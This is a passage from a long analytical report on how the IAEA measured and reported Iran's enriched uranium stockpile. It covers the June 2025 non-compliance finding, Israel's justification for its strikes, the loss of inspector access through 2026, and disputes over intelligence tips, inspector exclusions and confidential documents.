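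The main ground for the Board's finding was Iran's failure to explain the particles and the missing metal, not its stockpile of 60 percent uranium. The Board would have had the same grounds even if Iran had shipped all that uranium abroad in May 2025. If Iran had instead explained every particle and produced the metal, the main ground would have gone, though Iran would still have held enough uranium for nine bombs.

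By 2023 Israel's red line concerned enrichment above 60 percent, and inspectors had not reported any stock above that level. The Board's finding therefore did not show that Iran had crossed that line or moved closer to it. In his statement of 9 June, Grossi treated the old sites and the stockpile as separate matters, drawing on a different report for each. He said that the stockpile of "over 400 kg" "adds to the complexity" of the issues he had described.

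The old sites and the 408.6 kg stockpile were still connected. A government that hid uranium work for years and then cleaned up the sites gives inspectors less reason to believe that it has declared all its uranium. The agency also reported that Iran had obtained some of the agency's confidential documents, including questions that inspectors meant to ask. A reader of both reports could reasonably worry more about the stockpile after reading about the old sites, but that worry would rest on an inference about Iran's trustworthiness, which the Board's finding did not measure.

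In the preamble, the Board repeated in some detail the agency's conclusions about Iran's old undeclared nuclear programme, but it left out the sentence about "no credible indications" of a current one. Anyone who read only the resolution would have learned about the past programme and that the agency could not rule out diversion, but not that the agency had found no credible sign of such a programme continuing.

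### The finding of September 2005

The Board had found Iran in non-compliance once before, on 24 September 2005, and the 2025 resolution reuses some of the earlier wording. Both resolutions begin the finding with "Iran's many failures" and cite the same article of the Statute.

| | September 2005 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 22 for, 1 against, 12 abstaining | 19 for, 3 against, 11 abstaining |
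| Russia and China | Abstained | Voted against |
| Ground for the finding | Breaches described in a 2003 report | Failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material |
| On diversion | No finding, but an "absence of confidence" in peaceful purposes | Agency unable to verify that there had been none |
| Iran's enrichment at the time | Suspended | Up to 60 percent |
| Report to the Security Council | February 2006 | September 2026 |

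The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards, September 24, 2005* (2005) records the 2005 vote. That resolution did not set a date for reporting Iran to the Security Council either, as RFE/RL (2005) noted the same day. But the Board reported Iran less than five months later, and the Council then ordered Iran to halt enrichment and imposed sanctions when Iran refused.

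In 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because of concealment. Iran's stock of enriched uranium was negligible at the time, and European governments were trying to persuade it to give up enrichment before it had properly begun. Between April 2021 and May 2025 Iran built up its whole stock of 60 percent enriched uranium, and the Board passed several resolutions demanding cooperation but made no finding of non-compliance. The Board's verdict was not designed to gauge how near Iran was to a bomb, and it would have been useless for that purpose in both periods.

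The 2025 finding was narrower than the earlier one in that it faulted Iran for failing to cooperate in an investigation, not for the original breaches. But it also added the formal statement under Article 19, which put on record that the agency could not do its main job in Iran. Israel's diplomats used that statement within days.

### The case Israel made

Netanyahu announced the attack in a recorded address. According to the text printed in Israel Hayom's *Netanyahu's historic words*, he said that Iran had produced enough highly enriched uranium for nine atom bombs, and repeated the number. He also said that in recent months Iran had taken steps "to weaponize this enriched uranium" that it had never taken before, and that it could produce a weapon within a year, perhaps within a few months.

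He did not mention the Board's resolution, passed hours earlier, or any Israeli red line. He did not claim that Iran had enriched above 60 percent.

Israel cited the resolution afterwards. *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025; S/2025/390) conveyed a letter from the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, to the Security Council. Sa'ar wrote that "reliable intelligence" had confirmed in recent months that Iran was speeding up secret work on a weapon. He then cited the Board's determination of non-compliance and said that Iran had responded by expanding enrichment. He gave no weight for the uranium and no number of bombs. That same week, Ambassador Daniel Meron quoted both of the Board's findings to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and described the 60 percent uranium as "military-grade" (*Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron*).

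Israel's argument thus had parts that outsiders could check and a part that they could not.

| What Israeli officials said | What the IAEA had published |
|---|---|
| Iran had uranium for nine bombs | 408.6 kg at 60 percent, which is nine bombs' worth by the agency's planning rule if enriched further |
| Iran was in non-compliance | The Board's finding of 12 June, about cooperation over undeclared material |
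| The agency could not verify that there had been no diversion | The same resolution, with no evidence that diversion had happened |
| Iran had begun new steps towards a weapon | Nothing; the May report had "no credible indications" of a current structured programme |

The argument for attacking then depended on the claim in the last row. Iran had held several bombs' worth of 60 percent uranium for more than a year, and questions about its old sites had gone unanswered for even longer. Only the alleged weapons work was both new and urgent. The Arms Control Association noted that neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

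In 2012 Netanyahu drew his red line at uranium because he thought the weapons workshops were unlikely to be found. In 2025 he said he knew what was happening in such places. He now gave about the same time for building a whole weapon as he had once given for the detonator alone. He may well have had better information by then, since Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme deeply enough to find and kill more than a dozen of its scientists, but people outside the intelligence services could not tell.

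### What Grossi said about proof

Grossi gave several interviews during the war, and his answers stayed close to the May report. On 17 June he told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic weapons effort. The next day he told Sky News that "we could not affirm" any such effort at the moment, as quoted in Ukrainian News' *IAEA does not believe Iran was trying to build nuclear weapons*. That headline went further than Grossi, who had not denied that such an effort existed. The agency had also lost most of its means of looking for one.

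IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said in a CNN interview on 19 June, quoted in News Sniffer's *UN watchdog report 'hardly' justification for attack on Iran*, that his report "could hardly be a basis for military action". He said any decision to attack was political and had "nothing to do with what we are saying". The next day he told the Security Council that armed attacks on nuclear facilities should never take place.

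Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, replied on X, "This is too late, Mr. Grossi", and accused the agency of being a partner in the war, The Jerusalem Post reported. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Grossi's "procrastination paved the way" for Israel, according to Rudaw.

The charge of lateness is only partly fair. The key sentence had been in the agency's report since 31 May, and journalists had the text that day. But Grossi left it out of his statement to the Board on 9 June, in which he stressed that he could not give an assurance that the programme was peaceful. Both points were true and were in the same report. Israel's government had already chosen to emphasise the second when the report came out. Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog* recorded the government as saying that the findings showed that the programme was not peaceful and that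 Tehran was determined to complete its weapons programme.

### Was the finding a pretext?

Baghaei said that Israel had used the resolution as a pretext. This is a largely accurate description of how Israel defended the attack afterwards. Sa'ar and Meron both justified the strike by new weapons work but quoted a finding about old uranium to support it, and neither explained that the finding did not concern the new work.

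The evidence is mostly against the stronger version of the charge, that the Board's vote gave Israel a green light without which it would not have attacked. In a video message on the day of the attack, Netanyahu said that he had ordered the destruction of the nuclear programme in November 2024 and had first planned the strike for the end of April 2025. If so, he had decided to attack before the agency wrote its assessment. He had an interest in appearing resolute, but the scale of the first wave supports his account, because no air force could improvise overnight an operation that struck Natanz and killed military commanders and scientists in their homes.

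There were also signs of a coming attack in the days before the vote. On 11 June the US State Department announced it was withdrawing non-essential staff from the Middle East. On 12 June an unnamed senior Israeli politician told Iran International that "preparations are in place" for a strike if the talks that Sunday failed. Israel attacked two days before the talks were due, so he was either misinformed about the date or disguising it, but his remark is still decent evidence that Israel was ready.

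The sponsors wrote support for the negotiations into the resolution and postponed the referral, so they did not act as if they were authorising an attack. After the American strikes on 22 June, President Emmanuel Macron of France, one of the four sponsors, said he shared the aim of keeping Iran from a bomb but saw "no legality" in the strikes. The United States' position was more ambiguous. It helped draft a resolution that favoured diplomacy, but it was moving its staff out of range before the vote and joined the attack ten days after it.

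That leaves the possibility that Israel had long meant to attack and picked the day to follow the vote. The Board had decided in November 2024 that the assessment must arrive by spring, and its regular June meeting opened on the 9th. By 6 June Albright and colleagues were writing that the United States and the Europeans would reportedly seek a resolution that week. An Israeli planner who wanted diplomatic cover could have waited for it, but the weather, the talks in Muscat or the state of Iran's air defences could have led to the same date without any regard for the Board. Only Israeli records could show which happened, though Netanyahu's silence about the resolution on the first day counts a little against the idea that he had been waiting for it.

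Sa'ar wrote that Iran had escalated "rather than complying with its obligations", but Iran had less than a day between the Board's demand for action without delay and the first bombs. Israel could correctly reply that the Board had been making much the same demands since June 2020, in five earlier resolutions, and that Iran had used the day to announce another enrichment plant. But the Board had just set up a procedure in which a second vote would follow if Iran still refused, and that procedure had not yet started.

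The process ended in September 2026, when the Board sent the June 2025 finding and later resolutions to the Security Council. The questions about the old uranium were no closer to an answer. In June 2026, Grossi had told the Board that Iran had not engaged with the agency on any of them during the quarter (IAEA 2026).

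## What happened to the measurement after the strikes?

The IAEA's last figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium is 440.9 kg at 60 percent, as of 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. By November 2026, inspectors had not seen that uranium for seventeen months and did not know how much was left or where Iran was keeping it.

### The last estimate

In the final week before the war, inspectors visited both places where Iran produced 60 percent uranium, Fordow on 10 June and the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. When the bombing began, the agency stopped all inspections, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of June it had withdrawn its inspectors from the country.

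In September 2025 the IAEA published an estimate of Iran's enriched uranium stock on the day of the attack. It combined Iran's declarations, the inspectors' checks up to 12 June and, where those left gaps, calculations based on the plants' past operation. The stock totalled 9,874.9 kg. The 20 percent material, which Fordow was using as feed, had fallen by 90.4 kg since mid-May to 184.1 kg. In November the IAEA reported that it had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent, so less than 2 percent of that figure was calculated. As a record of a single day, the estimate is about as good as any the agency had published since 2021.

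The IAEA's measurement soon went out of date. On the first day of the attack, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi answered the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded plant. Iran has sent the agency no accounts for the bombed plants since then. Araghchi's letter gave the inspectors good reason to wonder whether Iran had moved uranium, but it does not prove that Iran did.

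On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body, decides that Iran's conditions have been met. Grossi replied that no domestic law could suspend the safeguards agreement. In practice, each inspection now depended on the Council's consent.

The IAEA printed the same stockpile figures, to a tenth of a kilogram, in its reports of November 2025, February 2026 and June 2026. Someone glancing at them could have thought they were current, but the agency warned in the accompanying text that they were not. By February it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile.

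### Why verification is overdue

The IAEA sets "timeliness goals" for how often inspectors check each kind of material, and for highly enriched uranium the goal is one month. That is slightly longer than the one to three weeks the agency estimates it takes to turn weapons-grade gas into metal, so monthly checks give other governments only a small margin. The next check of Iran's stock was due in mid-July 2025. The IAEA says it wrote to Tehran on 30 July that verification was overdue, and by November it was calling it "long overdue".

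The goal is a performance target for the agency, so missing it is not in itself a breach by Iran. The agency alleges that Iran breached the 1974 agreement by failing to provide the required reports and access.

At Goldston's rate of one bomb's worth of material every 25 days, a single surviving cascade would need about seven and a half months to enrich the whole stock to weapons grade. Inspectors have been away for more than twice as long. Iranian officials have said that Iran is no longer enriching, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The agency has reported no sign of a working cascade, but it has had no way of checking.

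The uranium record is easier to repair than the centrifuge record, because inspectors who got back to the cylinders could weigh them. But if some cylinders had burst, inspectors might find only nine tenths of the 60 percent uranium intact and be told by Iran that the rest was in the rubble. The missing tenth would be 44 kg, slightly more than one nuclear weapon's worth, and weighing the remainder would not show whether the strikes had scattered it or somebody had taken it.

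### The Isfahan plant

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency by letter that it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth declared enrichment plant after two at Natanz and one at Fordow. It said the design documents were ready for inspectors to examine at the plant. The agency replied that day that it would come on 13 June, and Iran agreed. Israel attacked in the early hours of the 13th, and the agency cancelled the visit.

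No inspector has seen the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant since the strikes. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks", which the agency could not confirm because it did not know where the plant was. The agency asked Iran twice that month to let inspectors examine the design, and offered to do so at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran instead of at the site. In its November 2026 report, quoted by Reuters, the agency said it had become "increasingly concerned" and still did not know the plant's "exact location, status for safeguards purposes or whether it contains nuclear material".

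The best guess is that the plant is inside a mountain at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) assessed that Iran had meant to build it in the tunnel complex there, which the June strikes heavily damaged. Diplomats gave Reuters the same location, although one senior diplomat said its location was still unknown.

The agency wrote in its report of 27 February 2026 that Iran had stored uranium gas enriched to 20 and 60 percent in the same tunnels, and that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. This was the first time the agency had reported where Iran kept such material, according to The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says* (2026). In 2022, Davenport had found it reassuring that Iran stored the gas away from its centrifuges, but that reassurance would no longer hold if the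 tunnels also contained an enrichment plant.

Iran can fairly point out that it declared the plant and that the bombing prevented inspectors' first visit. But if Iran had still been applying modified Code 3.1, which requires early notice of new plants, inspectors would have had the design, and presumably the location, before the war.

### The Cairo agreement

Iran and the agency spent the summer of 2025 negotiating the inspectors' return. On 14 August Iran proposed a "new Arrangement" under which the agency would request visits to undamaged plants case by case. Iran would report on the bombed plants within a month of completing the deal, and the two sides would then negotiate access to them. Grossi replied that the 1974 agreement already gave inspectors their rights and that Iran could not suspend it.

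Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September. It set out procedures for inspections at all of Iran's declared plants, and Iran agreed to report on the bombed plants and their uranium "at the earliest possible time", with no fixed date. Grossi told the Board the next day that the text was not public because it dealt with how to carry out safeguards (IAEA, 2025). Outsiders therefore could not check Iran's compliance against the text.

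Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) warned that the agreement was already in trouble because UN sanctions were about to return. The sanctions returned on 28 September. By mid-November, inspectors had visited seven of the thirteen plants that the war had left undamaged but none of the bombed ones, and Iran had not sent the report it had promised.

On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to include the quantities, locations, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium in each quarterly report. The vote was 19 to three with 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. Iran told the agency the same day that the Cairo agreement was terminated, and Araghchi blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation. The resolution only partly explains the termination, since Iran had already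 publicly declared the deal void without formally telling the agency.

The termination also changed less than it appeared to. Iran kept admitting inspectors to undamaged plants through the winter, and by late February 2026 they had visited all of them except an unfinished power station that held no nuclear material. They still had not seen any of the plants where Iran had enriched uranium or stored the 60 percent gas.

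### A second war and four more Board meetings

In February 2026 American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva, and Grossi attended to advise on verification. They met for the second time on 26 February, and technical discussions were due in Vienna the following week. On 27 February the agency sent out its quarterly report. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the agency stopped its inspections again.

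The timing resembles that of June 2025, when Israel attacked two weeks after a quarterly report. That report had shown a fast-growing stock, but the February 2026 report repeated an eight-month-old estimate and listed what the agency could not verify, so it could not show that Iran had moved closer to any limit.

The attacks damaged the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant and a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station. The agency's assessment had barely changed when it next reported, in June, despite three months of war, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). In February the agency had said it could not verify the size of the stockpile "at the affected facilities". However, it dropped those words in June because it could no longer check the uranium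 at the undamaged plants either, apart from Bushehr.

On 10 June the Board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to tell Iran to hand over complete information on its nuclear material and give inspectors the access to verify it. According to the IAEA text, the agency had been unable to draw any conclusion for 2025 about the material Iran had previously declared. A week later Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in Islamabad, but it soon collapsed. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that Washington broke it within three weeks by resuming its attacks (Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*).

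| Board meeting | Plants inspectors had reached in the previous quarter | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Bushehr | Put off reporting Iran to the Security Council |
| November 2025 | Bushehr and four undamaged plants in Tehran | Asked for figures on the stockpile, 19 to 3 |
| March 2026 | Five more undamaged plants | Put off reporting Iran again |
| June 2026 | Bushehr | Told Iran to declare its uranium, 21 to 3 |
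| September 2026 | None | Reported Iran to the Security Council, 23 to 3 |
| November 2026 | Bushehr | Heard a joint Western call for access |

As access shrank, support for the resolutions grew from 19 votes in June 2025, when the Board found Iran in non-compliance, to 23 by September 2026. The increase shows that more governments had lost patience, but the Board knew no more about the uranium than it had a year earlier.

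The agency's report of 13 November 2026 changed little. Inspectors had visited only Bushehr, from 12 to 15 September. The reactor there runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent. The agency encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would bring the inspectors back. At the Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said inspectors had long been ready to return (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

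### Iran's reason for refusing

Iran has given the same explanation since early 2026. In February it wrote to the agency that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would create the conditions for cooperation. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that in November Iran said talks on inspections could not resume amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president against its nuclear sites. Iran still professed a "firm commitment" to full inspections once conditions allowed.

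In September, Najafi argued that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend an obligation that unforeseen events have made impossible to perform, and that the agency itself had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. The danger was real, as that same week the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan (Associated Press, 2026).

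Other parts of his case are weaker. He told the Board that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations", but the law of July 2025 explicitly suspends cooperation. He said that the agency had stopped its work unilaterally, but the agency had recorded Iran's agreement at the time. The danger to inspectors also doesn't explain why Iran sent no written account of its uranium. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western governments cited the agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason was keeping inspectors out of the bombed plants. That view covers hazards such as radiation, but not Iran's fear of another air raid.

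Iran has a stronger reason for silence than the safety of the inspectors. A report stating how much uranium had survived, and in which tunnel, would help anyone planning to bomb or seize it. Iran came close to this argument in its November 2026 letter about the American reward, which asked that nobody disclose, misuse or exploit what the agency knew. The Board's November 2025 resolution had asked for the locations of the uranium, in reports that usually leaked within hours. A government under threat of attack therefore has a practical reason to hide even a stock it does not intend to use. Iran is still bound by its obligations, and the agency has offered to discuss safeguards methods that take account of its security concerns.

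### Thresholds without a public figure

Governments that want to judge Iran's programme now use satellite images, their own intelligence and demands that do not depend on a quantity.

The agency relies on commercial satellite images, which outsiders can also buy and study. The images can show a damaged building or a truck at a tunnel entrance, but not the weight or enrichment of the gas in a cylinder. The agency saw activity at Natanz and Fordow during the winter of 2025 to 2026 and wrote that it could not confirm the activity's purpose without access. Trucks outside the Isfahan tunnels might have been removing uranium, repairing the entrance or blocking it against another attack.

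President Trump's warnings depend on this kind of observation. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington institute that favours pressure on Iran, reports that he said the United States was closely watching the bombed plants and might take further military action if needed. He also mentioned Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site Iran is still building. As FDD relays it, Trump named places but no quantity, enrichment level or type of activity. Iran could reasonably conclude that enriching uranium at Pickaxe Mountain would bring an attack, but it would be harder for it to know whether clearing rubble at Fordow would.

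The most definite demand is for no enrichment at all. The Security Council resolutions that returned in September 2025 order Iran to suspend enrichment, and the Board repeated that obligation in November (IAEA). Iran rejects the resolutions as void. A ban on enrichment is easier to state than Netanyahu's 250 kg limit, and it would have avoided the 2013 dispute about whether powder counted as gas. But it is much harder to verify. Inspectors could check the 250 kg limit by weighing the 20 percent gas in Iran's declared plants. To confirm that Iran was not enriching anywhere, they would need access to every possible site and a count of its centrifuges, and they have neither.

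Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, objected to the lack of access itself. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* quotes him as saying after the June 2026 vote that Iran's refusal to cooperate and grant access "cannot continue", and reports that he called for a referral to the Security Council. He was not stating a trigger for force. But access is one thing the IAEA can still measure, since each quarterly report lists the plants that inspectors entered. The public could therefore check whether Iran had met the terms of a threat tied to access, but carrying out that threat would punish Iran for a gap that the attacks had helped to create.

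Chatham House predicted in September 2025 that, without inspectors, diplomacy would have to rely on each country's own intelligence and negotiators would have no commonly agreed facts. The published statements about the stockpile bear this out. Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) carried a Reuters report that much of the uranium "is thought to have survived". Three months later FDD wrote that nobody knew whether the stocks had survived and that Iran was not believed to have recovered them. Neither gave a source that a reader could check. In 2013, by contrast, Netanyahu's office and its critics at the Arms Control Association drew opposite conclusions from the same table of weights.

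The old figure is still cited. JNS said in late 2025 that the 440.9 kg was potentially enough for ten bombs, and credited the IAEA with the count. The figure can support very different claims about the present, because nobody outside Iran can say how much of the uranium is usable.

Iran has also lost a way to show publicly that it has reduced its stock. While the 2012 line applied, it could turn some of its 20 percent gas into powder, and the next quarterly report would show a smaller stock. In November 2026 it could have diluted all of its 60 percent uranium, but the published figure would not have changed unless it had first let the inspectors in.

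## Could either side bend the measurement?

Israel and Iran both had ways to influence what the IAEA published. Israel could tell the agency about places it wanted inspectors to visit. Iran could refuse individual inspectors and withhold any access its safeguards agreement did not require. Neither side could easily change the weight of a cylinder once inspectors were weighing it.

### The archive and the warehouse

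Early in 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of the records of Iran's old weapons programme. Netanyahu unveiled them on 30 April, eight days before the United States left the 2015 deal. The Institute for Science and International Security studied the records. According to The Algemeiner's *Israeli Intelligence Trove Reveals Shortcomings of Iran Nuclear Inspections by IAEA* (2018), it concluded that in 2003 Iran was running a programme, the AMAD Plan, to build five nuclear weapons and prepare an underground test site in case Iran's leaders decided to test.

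That September Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a "secret atomic warehouse" in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. As Davenport recounts, he showed a photograph of the building and said it held 300 tons of equipment, including 15 kg of radioactive material. He said Israel had shared its intelligence with the IAEA, and he urged the agency to investigate. Iran said the building was a carpet-cleaning business, according to The Algemeiner's *IAEA and US Pressure Iran Over Uranium Particles at ‘Atomic Warehouse’* (2020). A US State Department official backed the call for a visit, but The Jordan Times reported that a US intelligence official called Netanyahu's claims "somewhat misleading", because nothing in the warehouse would help Iran speed up work that the deal banned.

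Yukiya Amano, the Japanese diplomat who ran the agency before Grossi, replied on 2 October without mentioning Turquzabad. He said the agency sent inspectors to sites "only when needed". The Israeli Prime Minister's Office answered the same day, in *PMO on the IAEA Statement 2 October 2018* (2018), that there was "no reason to wait" and that the agency should send monitors with Geiger counters at once.

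The delay did matter. From early November, the agency could see scraping and landscaping at Turquzabad in commercial satellite images. Inspectors took samples in February 2019, more than four months after the speech. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had dismantled some containers on the spot and moved others, intact, to an unknown location during 2018. But in his speech, Netanyahu had also told Iran which building to clear. Unless Iran had already moved the containers by September, leaving the matter with the agency would have given Israel a better chance of catching them in place.

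The samples contained processed natural uranium, slightly depleted uranium and low-enriched uranium with traces of uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors. The results leaked in June 2019, but the agency did not confirm them publicly until that November. The results supported the central part of the tip. The agency concluded that the containers had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both, but it did not confirm either of Netanyahu's figures, 300 tons and 15 kg.

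### How the agency checks what states supply

Amano said in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* that the agency uses all the information it has but "does not take any information at face value". Its staff review whatever a government hands over, compare it with what they know from other sources, and reach their own assessment. They do not discuss the information in public, which protects the governments that supply it but means that outsiders cannot tell how much weight a particular Israeli document carried.

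Some of the conclusions the agency drew from its results did not suit Israel. The agency thought that containers from Varamin, a pilot plant that Iran had closed years earlier, had ended up at Turquzabad. But it also wrote that the work at Varamin could not account for the several kinds of altered uranium at Turquzabad, a finding that anyone fitting the evidence to a ready-made story would have had reason to leave out. In January 2022 the agency stopped treating its questions about Lavisan-Shian as outstanding, because it did not expect further effort to produce anything. It did the same for Marivan in 2023, after Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium there. It did not change its view of what Iran had done at either place.

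In June 2025, Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA complained that the main conclusions of Grossi's report were "entirely derived" from Israeli claims. This overstates the case, because inspectors had collected uranium particles themselves. The mission also complained that nine of the report's 22 pages covered four places when the Board had mentioned only two. That complaint is wrong, because the Board had asked about "past and present outstanding issues", which included the two closed cases.

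A milder version of the first complaint is harder to dismiss. Inspectors would probably never have sampled Turquzabad without the tip, so Israel influenced where they looked. A government hostile to Iran can choose which leads to pass on and when. That matters less if the sampling is sound, because a tip cannot put uranium at a site. Iran says saboteurs planted the uranium, and that no camera recorded them because cameras went up only after the media had named the site. In 2022 the Arms Control Association said this explanation "strains credulity".

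Israel's information had no comparable route into the stockpile figures, which came from weighing cylinders at plants that Iran had declared.

### Iran's choice of inspectors

A state may reject any inspector the agency proposes and may later withdraw its approval. On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors at once. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, people with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement permitted the step but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented.

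Iran's explanation for excluding inspectors changed over time. Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports that the foreign ministry first called it retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Davenport's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (2023) reports that a month later Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, blamed the inspectors themselves, saying they had "politically oriented agendas". By June 2025 Iran's mission was arguing that Iran could not fully trust inspectors from three European states that had acted against it on the Board. Iran did not identify an error in the inspectors' measurements in any of these explanations.

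The mission added that 125 inspectors remained and that the agency had carried out 493 inspections in Iran in 2024. Those numbers are fair evidence that Iran had not shut the agency out, but they are weaker as a reply to Grossi, who was complaining about the loss of particular skills. Weighing a cylinder takes less experience than noticing that operators have connected their cascades in a new way. The agency went on publishing the stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram, so the removals probably did little to reduce its accuracy there. But they could have delayed the agency in spotting a sprint to weapons-grade uranium, when estimates of breakout time had already fallen to days.

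### Two accusations about confidential papers

Each side also accused the other of misusing secrets. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025), the agency reported in May 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed its highly confidential documents. Grossi told reporters that this dated back a few years, JNS reported. A government that has read the inspectors' questions can prepare its answers before the inspectors arrive. Iran called the allegation slander and said that the matter would stay on its agenda until the agency withdrew the allegation.

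Iran countered that the agency had given Israel confidential documents. The main source here, the encyclopedia article *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*, relays the claim but does not establish it. Israel would not have needed confidential documents to follow the stockpile, because it receives the quarterly reports as a member state. Plant layouts and staff names would be far more useful for planning an attack. Iran's fear that such details might leak out was reasonable, given how quickly governments leaked the reports and how many of its scientists Israel had killed. But governments' leaks to journalists are not evidence that inspectors were passing their notes to Israeli intelligence.

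### Does censure reliably cost the agency access?

Iran has openly used access as leverage. In September 2023 Eslami told Grossi not to expect the extra monitoring they had agreed on that March to progress until governments lifted sanctions. Three years later, according to the Arms Control Association, President Pezeshkian told Fox News that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. Eslami was bargaining largely over voluntary measures, as a state is free to do, but Pezeshkian's condition also covered inspections that the safeguards agreement already required.

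Opponents of Board resolutions often warn that Iran will punish the inspectors. The next table sets out what Iran did after six of them.

| Resolution | Iran's reply | What happened to access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2022 | Had 27 cameras and other equipment removed; installed more advanced centrifuges | The agency lost future recordings from those cameras |
| 17 November 2022 | Began making 60 percent uranium at Fordow within days; said it would double the cascades there | No loss; Iran agreed to more monitoring in March 2023 |
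| 5 June 2024 | Refused to readmit the rejected inspectors or apply modified Code 3.1 | No new loss, but nothing regained |
| 21 November 2024 | Switched to richer feed at Fordow on 5 December, sharply raising 60 percent output | Slightly better; stricter safeguards at the Isfahan fuel plant from February 2025 |
| 12 June 2025 | Announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and better centrifuges for Fordow | War stopped all inspections the next day |
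| 20 November 2025 | Ended the Cairo agreement | Visits to undamaged plants went on; the bombed plants stayed closed |

June 2022 is the only clear case of Iran taking away something that inspectors already had. Even then, Iran had begun disconnecting cameras before the vote, and the agency could not watch the recordings anyway.

The June 2025 case is disputed. Press TV (2025), an Iranian state broadcaster, reported that parliament had passed the law suspending cooperation in protest at the resolution, which it said the attackers had cited as justification. But when the law took effect, almost three weeks after the vote on the resolution, the IAEA (2025) had already withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, so the war was probably the larger cause.

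The other large losses did not follow a censure either. Iran ended the deal's monitoring in February 2021 under a law that its mission attributes to the American withdrawal and Europe's failure to make up for it. It rejected the inspectors in 2023 without any new resolution. A group of governments had only read out a complaint to the Board that month. The complaint, in the Danish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement*, was about an earlier removal and visas that Iran had denied to agency officials. After the resolution of June 2020, Iran let inspectors into two places it had kept closed, though it says it did so voluntarily and in good faith.

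Iran more often responded to censure by enriching more uranium or announcing that it would. This raised the reported figure that worried Israel without interfering with how inspectors measured it. After the vote of November 2024, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent more than doubled in about six months. Iran's mission argues that the vote wrecked a step on highly enriched uranium that Grossi had proposed and Iran had accepted. If so, the Board gained a report on old sites but lost a possible restraint on the material that mattered most. The resolution's sponsors could answer that Iran made its offer with a vote approaching and might have dropped it anyway.

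Six cases cannot show that the resolutions caused the expansion, since Iran may have already wanted to expand and used the votes as an opportunity. Iran was also slow to carry out some of its responses. In November 2022 it promised to raise the number of cascades at Fordow from eight to 16, but a year later, Davenport noted, there were still eight. All 16 were in place by May 2025.

When the Board was about to report Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, Tehran again warned that it would retaliate. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* noted that the Iranian mission's first reaction to the vote did not mention retaliation. Inspectors were at the Bushehr power station three days later, although by then Iran had little access left to withdraw.

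### Votes, money and Israel's own programme

The resolution of June 2025 opens by commending the "professional, independent and impartial efforts" of the agency's staff (IAEA (2025)). That is weak evidence of neutrality, because the governments that wrote it were also accusing Iran. Both sides' use of the agency's work to support their case is stronger evidence. Israel cited the agency's inability to rule out diversion. Iran's mission quoted the sentence about "no credible indications" of a current weapons programme, and cited the agency's conclusion that the uranium Iran had declared was still in peaceful use in 2024.

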